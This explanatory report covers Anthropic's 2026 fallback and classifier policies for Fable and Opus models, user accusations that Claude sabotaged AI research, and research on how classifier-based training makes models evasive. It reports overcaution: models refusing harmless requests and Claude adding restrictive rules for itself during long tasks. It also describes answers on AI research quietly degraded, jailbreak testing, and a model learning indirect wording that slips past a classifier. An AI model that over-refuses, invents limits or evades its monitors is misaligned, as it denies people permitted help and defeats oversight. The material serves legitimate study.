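Anthropic reversed the policy on 10 June. Flagged requests about building language models would visibly go to Opus 4.8, and developers would get a reason for each refusal. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*. Under the original policy, the user was still talking to Fable, in a deliberately weakened form. The article describes that policy as a silent switch to a weaker model, but the passage Willison quoted explicitly rules that out.

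Opus writes normally, so its answers should be as fluent as usual, but steering can make a model less coherent, as strong steering did with Llama and Mistral. Nobody outside Anthropic seems to have compared degraded answers with normal ones during the two days. That would have been hard, because a developer who got a bad suggestion about training software couldn't tell whether it was a degraded answer or an ordinary mistake by Fable.

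### Narrowing the biology filter

The hidden limits affected few people, but the biology classifier affected far more because Anthropic chose to launch with almost all biology questions blocked. The company judged that a narrow filter might miss a skilled attacker who disguised weapons work as ordinary research, and that waiting for a better filter would delay the release by weeks or months.

On 7 August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* announced a replacement classifier. The company had rewritten the rules it uses to generate the classifier's training data, describing harmless uses in detail, then asked experts for comments and retrained the classifier. In its own tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Fable could now help people interpret lab results or understand symptoms, and could give doctors more support. Requests about virology, toxicology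 and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, so Anthropic didn't recommend Fable for professional biology or drug development.

An 85% drop in flags doesn't by itself show that the classifier got better at telling harmless questions from dangerous ones, because raising the threshold would also reduce flags. Suppose the old classifier flagged 1,000 requests, 100 of them dangerous, and the new one flags 150. Those 150 could include all 100 dangerous requests or only 60, and the drop would be 85% either way.

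Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but the announcement doesn't give a false negative rate. It had published more about cybersecurity. At launch, an outside partner sent Fable harmful single-message requests, with and without 30 public jailbreak techniques, and Fable complied with none of them. Other testers spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, one that works on nearly any request, although UK AISI made progress towards one in a short trial. These tests deliberately look for weaknesses, so they don't measure the miss rate for ordinary traffic either.

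A figure published in October comes closer, but it measures a different system. After each answer, Claude writes a short assessment, hidden from users, of whether the conversation involved anything harmful. According to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*, these assessments catch 78% of the conversations that a more expensive classifier flags on Fable 5, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. They only mark conversations for later review and block nothing. Because the 78% measures agreement with another classifier, it doesn't account for harm that both miss.

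The biology figures also depend on what Anthropic counts as a mistake. A virologist working on a vaccine may send a harmless request and have it flagged. The virologist would call that a false positive, but Anthropic counts it as a correct flag because the classifier is supposed to catch dual-use work whoever asks for it. A classifier can therefore have a very low false positive rate and still make the model useless to an entire profession. Anthropic has since opened a verification programme that gives life science organisations looser filters. This addresses the problem better than retraining could, since the text of a request often can't show who is asking.

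### Later models and new charges

Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September 2026 with the same biology safeguards. For cybersecurity, Anthropic reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, without giving a rate, and began allowing the model to look for vulnerabilities in source code. Because the new model was better at hacking, the company kept a wide safety margin, and the filters still triggered more often than those on Opus 5. Artificial Analysis found that fallback models wrote about 4% of the output tokens when it ran its index on Fable 5.1. This can't be compared with the 8% for Fable 5, which was a share of tasks, because a task can count as a fallback even if the second model wrote very little of it.

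By October, stronger Opus models had similar rules. The table shows where flagged requests went, based on the Fable help page and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, which also covers Opus 5.5.

| Subject | Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Dual-use biology | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | No fallback rule |
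| Building frontier language models | An Opus model | Opus 5 | No fallback rule |
| Extracting the model's reasoning | An Opus model | Blocked outright | Blocked outright |

Opus 5 takes over biology questions from Fable and Opus 5.5 but has to pass its own risky cybersecurity requests down to Opus 4.8, because the filters are set by each model's ability in each subject. The same question can therefore be acceptable on one model and flagged on its successor a few months later, even if the question and the policy on harm haven't changed.

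The developer's guide also changed. By September, developers could let Anthropic choose the fallback based on the category of the flag, instead of listing models themselves. In the November version, automatic routing had no recommended fallback for attempts to extract the model's reasoning, even on Fable, and Anthropic told developers to change the prompt instead. By then, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 also had classifiers, but Haiku 5.5 had no automatic fallback on Anthropic's servers.

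False positives became more expensive. In June, a refusal that came before any output was free and didn't count towards a developer's usage limits. By the autumn, such a refusal counted towards the limits, and Anthropic charged for it if the flag concerned biology, building language models or extracting reasoning. If the developer had set up a fallback, the second model's answer cost extra, minus a credit for some repeated processing.

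Anthropic says the charge is meant to disrupt people who probe its safeguards at scale. That makes sense, because each free attempt is another chance to find a gap. It chose those three categories because it had measured few false positives in them as of September 2026. Cybersecurity refusals are still free if they come before any output, which suggests that the company knows it makes more mistakes there. But the virologist, whose request Anthropic thinks it was right to flag, now pays for the refusal.

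### New accusations in November

In late November 2026, some users again accused Claude of sabotaging their work. According to Soha's *Điều Anthropic thừa nhận về Claude*, startup founder Pietro Schirano, who also had a contract with Anthropic, said Claude tried to spoil AI research at every stage. He built a tool called DoNotSabotage to keep his work away from Claude. A dating service's founder complained that Claude had quietly added rules to ignore users' preferences about skin colour.

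Edwin Arbus, who handles community communications at Anthropic, denied that the company had trained Claude to sabotage anything or was degrading its answers about AI research. He acknowledged that it had degraded those answers for the first two days of Fable 5. He said users were now seeing excessive caution, in which Claude writes rules for itself during a long task and then follows them too strictly. Infobae's *Claude no sabotea el trabajo* (2026) adds that Anthropic advises users to have Claude review those rules and drop the ones it no longer needs.

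If Arbus is right, the problem is a conversation loop with no classifier in it, where a cautious sentence written early in the task restricts everything after it. His explanation fits the fact that Anthropic saw the problem in its internal work, which it has no reason to sabotage. The users' evidence is weak because much of it is Claude apologising when accused. Another founder, Drew Breunig, pointed out that chatbots nearly always apologise, even when they made the right choice. But Breunig also thought that Anthropic had lost the trust of people who work on frontier AI, and he cited its admission that it had limited the AI research abilities of a newer model, Fable 5.2. Because the hidden limits in June weakened some answers, users also can't easily rule out the same cause when they get another bad one.

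The limits on Fable 5.2 apparently come from changes to its training. Arbus described them as affecting what the model can do, not as covert interference. Unlike a fallback, a limit that comes from training has no moment when the software could notify the user.

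## Does training on classifier verdicts make models evasive?

Training on safety classifiers' verdicts can make a model evasive. The clearest case is from 2022, when Anthropic rewarded an assistant too heavily for being harmless, and the assistant began giving the same stock advice on any sensitive subject. Later methods also reward usefulness and produce fewer blunt refusals. But in experiments from 2026, small models trained on classifier-approved answers still refused far more harmless requests than they had before the training.

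### How a verdict reaches the weights

The most direct way to train on classifier verdicts is to fine-tune a model on answers that passed the classifier. In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) had a model answer harmful and harmless prompts, checked the answers with Llama Guard 3, and trained the model on the ones that passed. The model seldom refused harmful prompts on its own, so they told it to refuse them, then left that instruction out of the training examples.

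On harmless prompts, these examples have the same mix as the answers from a retry loop with no limit. Lee and colleagues prove that this mix is the smallest possible change that satisfies the filter. If p is the model's original distribution, p⁺ is the filtered one, and r is any distribution that contains only passing answers, then

KL(r ‖ p) = −log Z + KL(r ‖ p⁺)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and Z is the acceptance probability. The last term is zero only if r is p⁺ itself. Copying another model's safe answers therefore usually changes the model more than necessary.

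They also show that filtering can't change the average of any score between 0 and 1 by more than 1 − Z. If 98% of the answers to a prompt pass, the share of vague answers among the examples can rise by at most two percentage points. In the painkiller example only 36.5% passed, so the limit is 63.5 points, which rules out very little.

This guarantee covers only the training examples and doesn't extend to the model trained on them. A model that learns to refuse questions about making drugs may also start to refuse questions about taking them, even if no classifier ever flagged its answers to those. A retry loop can't make a model more cautious in this way.

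Reinforcement learning is the second route, with the classifier's score as the reward. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

objective = average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ original model)

A large β keeps the new model close to the old one, and a small β lets it chase the reward.

The third route is retraining on a system's own filtered output. A company might collect the answers that passed its filter, train its next model on them, and then do the same with that model's answers.

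### Why a stock refusal gets the best score

Suppose a classifier scores three kinds of answer to the painkiller question, with a score of 1 meaning completely safe. The scores are invented, and the classifier mistakenly gives the specific answer a low score.

| Answer | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward for safety alone | Reward for safety × helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific, with amounts | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
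| General advice | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Stock refusal | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |

When only safety counts, the stock refusal wins because it contains nothing to object to. How far the model moves towards it depends on β. The model that maximises the objective gives each answer y a probability proportional to

p(y) × exp(reward(y) / β)

With the same starting mix as before (70%, 25% and 5%), training on the safety score alone leads to these results:

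| β | Specific | General advice | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 40% | 9% |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 65% | 35% |
| 0.02 | 0% | 3% | 97% |

Training can make outputs much more evasive than retrying can. Retrying doesn't favour a refusal over general advice if both pass the classifier, but a graded reward keeps pushing the model towards the highest-scoring response, even when the scores differ by only 0.1.

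In theory, a yes-or-no verdict is safer in this respect. As β, the weight on the drift penalty, shrinks toward zero, the best model approaches the filtered distribution and goes no further. But with no drift penalty, a model that always writes the same passing sentence gets the full reward, so the objective doesn't reward variety.

Multiplying safety by helpfulness removes the stock refusal's advantage, but the model would still give general advice far more often than specific answers, about 92% to 8% at a β of 0.1. A helpfulness reward can therefore stop a model from refusing without correcting a classifier that misjudges the specific answers people need.

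Real reward schemes can contain the same incentive. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of models that read images as well as text, compares a scheme deliberately built to favour refusals with a revised version. Both schemes look up a risk label for the prompt and check the reply for refusal phrases.

| Prompt label | Original: refuse | Original: answer | Revised: refuse | Revised: answer |
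|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3.0 | −3.0 | +2.0 | −2.5 |
| Ambiguous | +2.0 | +0.5 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| Harmless | −1.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 | +1.0 |

Under the original scheme, refusing an ambiguous prompt always earns more reward than answering it. The model also has an incentive to refuse harmless prompts that it can't tell from risky ones. If a prompt could be either, refusing has the higher expected reward once the chance that it is risky exceeds one in three. The revised values raise that threshold only slightly, to 36%, so they mainly affect prompts labeled ambiguous.

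The original scheme also gives the full reward to any reply to a harmless prompt that contains no refusal phrase, however vague the reply is. The revised scheme adds points for using words from a reference answer. That should favour substantive replies, although a reply can include the right words and still make no sense.

A model can also learn to write indirectly if the classifier it is trained against misses harm that is only implied. After building its story filter, Redwood Research planned to train a single model by reinforcement learning, with the injury classifier as the reward, so that it would not need to generate and discard drafts. In one story from an early version of the filter, a character aimed a gun at a man and pulled the trigger. The classifier passed the continuation "It had the effect that you'd expect." A model trained against that classifier could learn to write such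 sentences more often, because they imply the injury without using words that the classifier would flag.

### The early assistants

The first large demonstration of the problem used human judgements instead of a safety classifier. Anthropic had crowdworkers compare pairs of answers, trained a preference model to predict their choices, and used the model's scores as the reward (*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2022).

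Many of the early assistants gave the same exaggerated responses to anything remotely sensitive. They recommended therapy or other professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers blamed too much optimisation for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. A reply like "I can't answer that" was probably enough to score very well on harmlessness, and learning when to give it is easier than learning to be useful.

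The data collection method made this worse. For the harmlessness comparisons, crowdworkers tried to provoke the assistant and picked the more harmful of two answers. The data therefore showed the model what to avoid, but not how to reply thoughtfully to a bad request.

The two goals conflicted strongly in one of the paper's tests. A preference model trained only on harmlessness comparisons did much worse than chance at predicting which answer people found more helpful, meaning it tended to prefer the less helpful one. When models were trained on both goals, the larger ones lost less accuracy on helpfulness. Giving harmlessness ten times as much weight cut that accuracy by 7.4% for the smallest preference model but by only 1.5% for a much larger one.

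Anthropic partly fixed the evasiveness by using more helpfulness prompts in training. Later that year, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) tried to remove it altogether in *Constitutional AI*. They had a model answer about 183,000 provocative prompts, then criticise and revise each answer four times, using one of 16 written principles each time. They fine-tuned a model on the revisions. A language model then compared pairs of the new model's answers using the principles, and they used its choices to train the preference model for a round of reinforcement learning. The comparisons for helpfulness still came from people.

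Bai and colleagues write that the resulting model was "virtually never evasive" and explained its objections to harmful requests, a judgment based on reading its answers rather than counting evasive ones. Crowdworkers also preferred it to the older assistants, but under new instructions. Anthropic had previously asked workers to choose the more harmless answer, which rewarded evasion. This time it told them to choose the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. Under the new instructions, the older assistant's harmlessness rating fell late in training, probably because it was becoming more evasive.

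Too much training made the model overly harsh, or led it to add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to provocative prompts. In one example, when asked about white supremacy, the model clearly rejects the idea and then assures the user that they are worthy exactly as they are. The reply isn't evasive, since it answers the question, but the reassurance would fit almost any reply.

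One remedy was to make the training labels less certain. In a standard preference model, the gap between the scores of two answers is the logarithm of the odds that one is preferred to the other. A label of 99% corresponds to a gap of 4.6, and a label of 60% to a gap of only 0.4. For the version that reasoned before each comparison, the researchers limited every label to between 40% and 60%, because otherwise the model learned to write more extreme replies. They also rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory answers. They judged these improvements by reading samples, so the size of the effect is unknown.

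*Llama 2* (2023) reports a similar problem with context distillation. In this technique, the model answers a provocative prompt after an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant", then trains on that answer without the instruction. When the original answer was already good, the new one was often less relevant and full of generic concerns, so Meta kept the new answer only if a safety reward model scored it higher than the original.

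According to Meta, this limited the damage. But the reward model scored safety, so a vague answer would still go into the training data if the model rated it slightly safer than a good original.

Meta also tested the effect of more safety data by keeping about 900,000 helpfulness examples and increasing the safety examples from none to about 100,000. The average helpfulness score stayed the same, but the model became more cautious on some questions. Even with all the safety data, it wrongly refused only about 0.05% of ordinary prompts. The rate was much higher on 210 harmless prompts chosen to look dangerous, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe, which is a kind of sweet.

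After safety training on a few thousand human-written examples, Llama 2 often gave safe replies that were more detailed than the annotators' own, so the training didn't always make its answers shorter or emptier.

### Scoring the answer instead of the request

These assistants learned largely to either answer a request or refuse it, so their response depends on how the request is worded. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes two prompts that ask for the same technical details about igniting fireworks from a distance. OpenAI's o3 model answered the neutral version in full and flatly refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious.

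For GPT-5, OpenAI switched to a method it calls safe-completion training. The model first learns from examples to choose between a full answer, a partial answer that stays general, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning then scores the finished answer:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1, and minor violations carry a smaller penalty than serious ones. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as explaining a refusal or pointing to a safer way to reach the user's goal.

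A fully harmful answer earns nothing because its safety score is zero, and a curt refusal earns almost nothing because it helps nobody. Without credit for indirect help, such as a well-explained refusal, the model would have little reason to choose between a harmful answer and a curt refusal on a truly dangerous request.

OpenAI tested the method by comparing two versions of a model similar to its o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. It also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, though those two differ in many other ways. Three to five reviewers judged each pair of answers to 2,000 real ChatGPT prompts, without seeing OpenAI's policy or knowing which model wrote which answer.

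| Model | Answers rated safe | Comparisons won on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal-trained copy | 87% | 30% |
| Safe-completion copy | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The remaining comparisons were ties. Reviewers also preferred the safe-completion models when they weighed helpfulness and safety together. This is good evidence that people would rather read a partial answer or an explained refusal than a refusal with no explanation. But the reviewers were judging other people's requests about illicit behaviour. Someone who needs a specific number may find a polite general answer no more useful than a refusal.

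OpenAI also had a model grade answers to about 9,000 prompts for helpfulness on a four-point scale, counting only safe answers. In the controlled comparison, scores rose by more than a point on malicious prompts but only slightly on harmless and ambiguous ones. A flat refusal scores 1 and safety education scores 2, so a model can gain a point on a malicious prompt just by adding advice to its refusal. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, including some harmless lookalikes, scores rose by about half a point with no loss of safety.

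Safe-completion training can also reward vagueness, because the policy allows general guidance where it forbids detail. On the fireworks question, GPT-5 declined to give numbers, named the relevant safety standards, and suggested asking the manufacturer for its specifications. The answer isn't evasive, because GPT-5 said what it was leaving out. Whether a model keeps doing this depends on how the helpfulness grader scores general answers that don't disclose their omissions.

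*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of similar training methods, which replace bare refusals with explanations and safer alternatives. With its own method, the model still refuses but is steered towards a more constructive refusal.

### Refusals of harmless questions in 2026

XSTest is a common test for over-refusal. Its 250 harmless questions, such as how to kill (stop) a running Python program, contain alarming words or subjects. Lee and colleagues used it to compare their approved-answer training with an older method, DirectRefusal, which teaches a model to refuse harmful prompts without reasoning about them first.

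| Model | Before safety training | After DirectRefusal | After ThinkSafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 5.2% refused | 83.6% refused | 6.4% refused |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.2% refused | 61.6% refused | 2.0% refused |

Refusing so much didn't make the smaller model especially safe. After DirectRefusal, it gave harmful answers to 43.9% of the prompts in HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, compared with 40.4% after ThinkSafe. Larger models refused less after DirectRefusal, with a refusal rate of 32.0% for Qwen3-4B, so the worst figures probably don't apply to the much larger models in commercial chatbots.

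ThinkSafe seems to do almost no harm on XSTest, but the results are different on WildBenign, the harmless prompts in a collection called WildJailbreak. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the method on five models and also measured refusals on WildBenign. They updated all the models' weights, whereas Lee and colleagues had trained only a small add-on.

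The table includes their own method, OPSA, which aims to change only the parts of an answer that matter for safety. A frozen copy of the model reads each prompt with an extra instruction, to refuse if the prompt is harmful or to help if it isn't. The model in training writes an answer without seeing the instruction, and at each token the training moves its probabilities towards the copy's. Little changes where the two already agree. On harmful prompts, they disagreed most in the first ten tokens, where the model starts either to comply or to refuse.

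| Model | Refused before | After ThinkSafe | After OPSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.2% | 24.4% | 7.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0% | 7.6% | 20.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.5% | 14.9% | 11.3% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 0.5% | 27.0% | 8.7% |
| R1-Distill-8B | 0.5% | 14.6% | 8.1% |

On average, refusals of these harmless prompts rose from 0.3% to 17.7% with ThinkSafe and to 11.3% with OPSA. On XSTest, the same models' refusal rate rose from about 1% to 2% or 3%. A developer who ran only XSTest could conclude that the training had almost no side effects.

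The WildBenign prompts come from a collection built around jailbreaks, although Fu and colleagues describe them as naturally distributed. Ordinary requests would probably lead to fewer refusals.

The filter may not have caused the increase. Both methods also train the model to refuse harmful prompts, which could lead it to refuse harmless ones even if no classifier had checked the examples. OPSA suggests this, because it doesn't filter its training answers. It uses safety verdicts only beforehand, to find the instruction that most often turns the frozen copy's unsafe answers into safe ones.

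Both tests also count only refusals, so they would miss a shift from direct answers to vague ones.

### Do the answers become more alike?

Preference training makes answers less varied even when the training doesn't target safety. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared reinforcement learning from human feedback with fine-tuning on examples. The models trained by reinforcement learning gave much less varied answers, including on a summarisation task where the reward measured only summary quality.

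The formula for the best model shows why. Suppose a model has ten equally likely ways to open an essay, and one of them gets 0.2 more reward than the others. At a β of 0.05, that opening's share of essays rises from 10% to 86%, even though readers might hardly notice that it is better. Any reward that is higher for some answers than for others has this effect, and a smaller β makes it stronger.

Anthropic's 2022 assistant lost variety in the same way. Its developers write that models trained by reinforcement learning typically have much less varied outputs. When they asked models to complete sentences like "The CEO was a", the trained models were less than a tenth as likely as ordinary language models to use a gendered term. The loss of variety also threatened the next round of training, because crowdworkers have less to choose between when a model writes similar answers. The team partly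 solved this problem by collecting answers from several versions of the model at once.

Safety rewards probably affect what a model's answers converge on more than whether they converge. Rewarding a model for good summaries makes its summaries more alike, while rewarding it only for harmlessness makes it repeat the same advice to see a therapist. The second outcome is worse for users, although both might get the same diversity score.

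A fair test would train two copies of a model with the same helpfulness reward and β, and add a safety reward to only one. Researchers could then compare the variety of the two models' answers on ordinary prompts and on subjects that classifiers often flag. OpenAI's two copies come close to this design, but both had safety training, so a difference between them would only show which kind of safety training reduces variety more.

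Bai and colleagues drew on several principles for revisions and comparisons to keep the answers varied. Using more principles didn't change how harmless the revisions were. They expected more principles to make the answers more diverse, which would give reinforcement learning a wider range of answers to explore, but they didn't measure diversity.

### Training on filtered output again and again

The effect of repeating the cycle depends on whether the classifier's verdicts are fixed or partly random. If the classifier always gives the same verdict on the same answer and the model copies its examples perfectly, all the damage happens in the first round. Every answer the new model writes will pass, so a second round has nothing to remove.

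With random verdicts, each round filters again. If the three kinds of painkiller answer pass 10%, 98% and 100% of the time, as in the earlier example, their shares change like this:

| Rounds of training | Specific | General advice | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| 1 | 19% | 67% | 14% |
| 2 | 2% | 81% | 17% |
| 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% |
| 50 | 0% | 65% | 35% |

Specific answers almost disappear in two rounds. After that, refusals slowly replace general advice because their pass rate is two points higher, a difference too small to notice in a single round.

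Small training sets remove rare answers even without a filter. If 1% of answers mention an important exception and a company trains a model on 100 randomly chosen answers, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions it. A model that copied those 100 answers perfectly would never mention the exception, and neither would later models trained only on its answers. The loss is less severe in real training because companies add new human-written text, which can bring lost answers back.

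A strict filter can leave little data to train on. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) trained models on safe answers from DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Many attacks still worked on the trained models. The researchers found that the reasoning behind the safe answers often contained risky patterns, such as showing no awareness of the danger. Removing every such example would have left only 6.6% of the data, so a company would need to generate about 15 answers for each one it kept.

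Filtering makes a single round of training much more effective at reducing harm. In an early experiment, *Distilled Self-Critique of LLMs with Synthetic Data* (2023) had a small model revise its own answers to harmful prompts and then trained it on the revisions. Its safety score rose from 0.16 to 0.65, and to 0.90 when the researchers kept only revisions that a reward model accepted. However, the reward model and the final test both used GPT-3.5 as the judge, and the test contained only harmful prompts, so a model that refused everything could have scored close to 1.

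### Classifiers that learn only from their own flags

Companies also retrain their classifiers, and the easiest texts to collect are the ones the old classifier flagged. In the earlier example of 10,000 answers, more than 90% of the flagged answers were harmless. If a company treats every flag as correct, the next classifier learns to repeat those mistakes with more confidence.

Human review of the flagged texts corrects their labels and should reduce false positives. But it can't find the one harmful answer the classifier missed, because reviewers see only flagged texts. Checking 1,000 random unflagged answers would have only about a 10% chance of finding it.

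Redwood Research's cheaper way to look for misses was to have people label texts that the classifier had only just accepted. If the threshold is a 99% chance of being safe, texts that score 99.1% should contain nine times as many mistakes as texts that score 99.9%. This works only if the scores are accurate probabilities, and Redwood described its own as "extremely uncalibrated". It also can't find harmful texts that the classifier scores as almost certainly safe.

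Training the language model against the same classifier makes such texts more important, because as the model stops writing the kinds of harm the classifier recognises, a larger share of the remaining harm will be the kind it misses. Redwood expected this second step to be much easier to evaluate, since checking a text with a classifier costs far less than asking a person. But if the same classifier is used for the check, the training would appear to have worked whether the model had stopped describing injuries or had only become more indirect about them.

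### Keeping the model direct

Apart from rewarding helpfulness, the most promising remedy is to train on pairs of similar prompts, one harmless and one harmful. In some pairs in *Safety for Whom?* (2026), both prompts concern the same event or institution, but one asks for a factual explanation and the other asks the model to argue for a cause. The researchers also generated harmless prompts with dangerous-sounding words, such as "morphine" in academic chemistry or "liquidate assets" in venture capital. A model that refuses whenever it sees such words gets these prompts wrong.

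Adding the pairs sharply reduced false refusals on new prompts near the boundary, while refusals of harmful prompts stayed high. Verifying the pairs brought no significant further improvement. Adding pairs addresses the cause of the problem more directly than weakening the reward for refusing, because it teaches the model which requests to refuse instead of making it refuse less overall. But it can only help with confusions that the developers think to include.

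Rule-based rewards split a policy into separate clauses and score an answer on each. Yuan and colleagues describe this as giving more precise feedback than a single preference score. A developer could, for instance, reward an explanation and penalise a lecture separately. The clauses also need to cover vagueness, since the reward doesn't penalise a fault that no clause covers.

A drift penalty can also protect harmless answers directly. Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025), in *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*, avoid teaching new refusals at all. They train the model to produce a special warning token when its answer is becoming harmful, and otherwise to write as it did before. Their training objective has three parts, which developers can weight as they like:

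loss = a × (missed warnings in harmful answers) + b × (drift after a warning) + c × (drift on harmless conversations)

Both drift terms are Kullback–Leibler divergences from the original model. A harmful request may still produce a harmful answer, but the service can read the probability of the warning token as the model writes and stop the answer before the user sees it.

In tests on three small models, this method caught many attacks and largely preserved scores on general knowledge. But training the model to warn from the start of an answer made the warning depend more on the prompt than on the answer, so the warning became more likely even when the model was refusing. For two of the models, the researchers therefore left the first few tokens of each answer out of the warning training.

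This approach again separates the verdict from the model's prose. The model can stay as direct as it was, but the developer once more has to decide what to do with a flagged answer.
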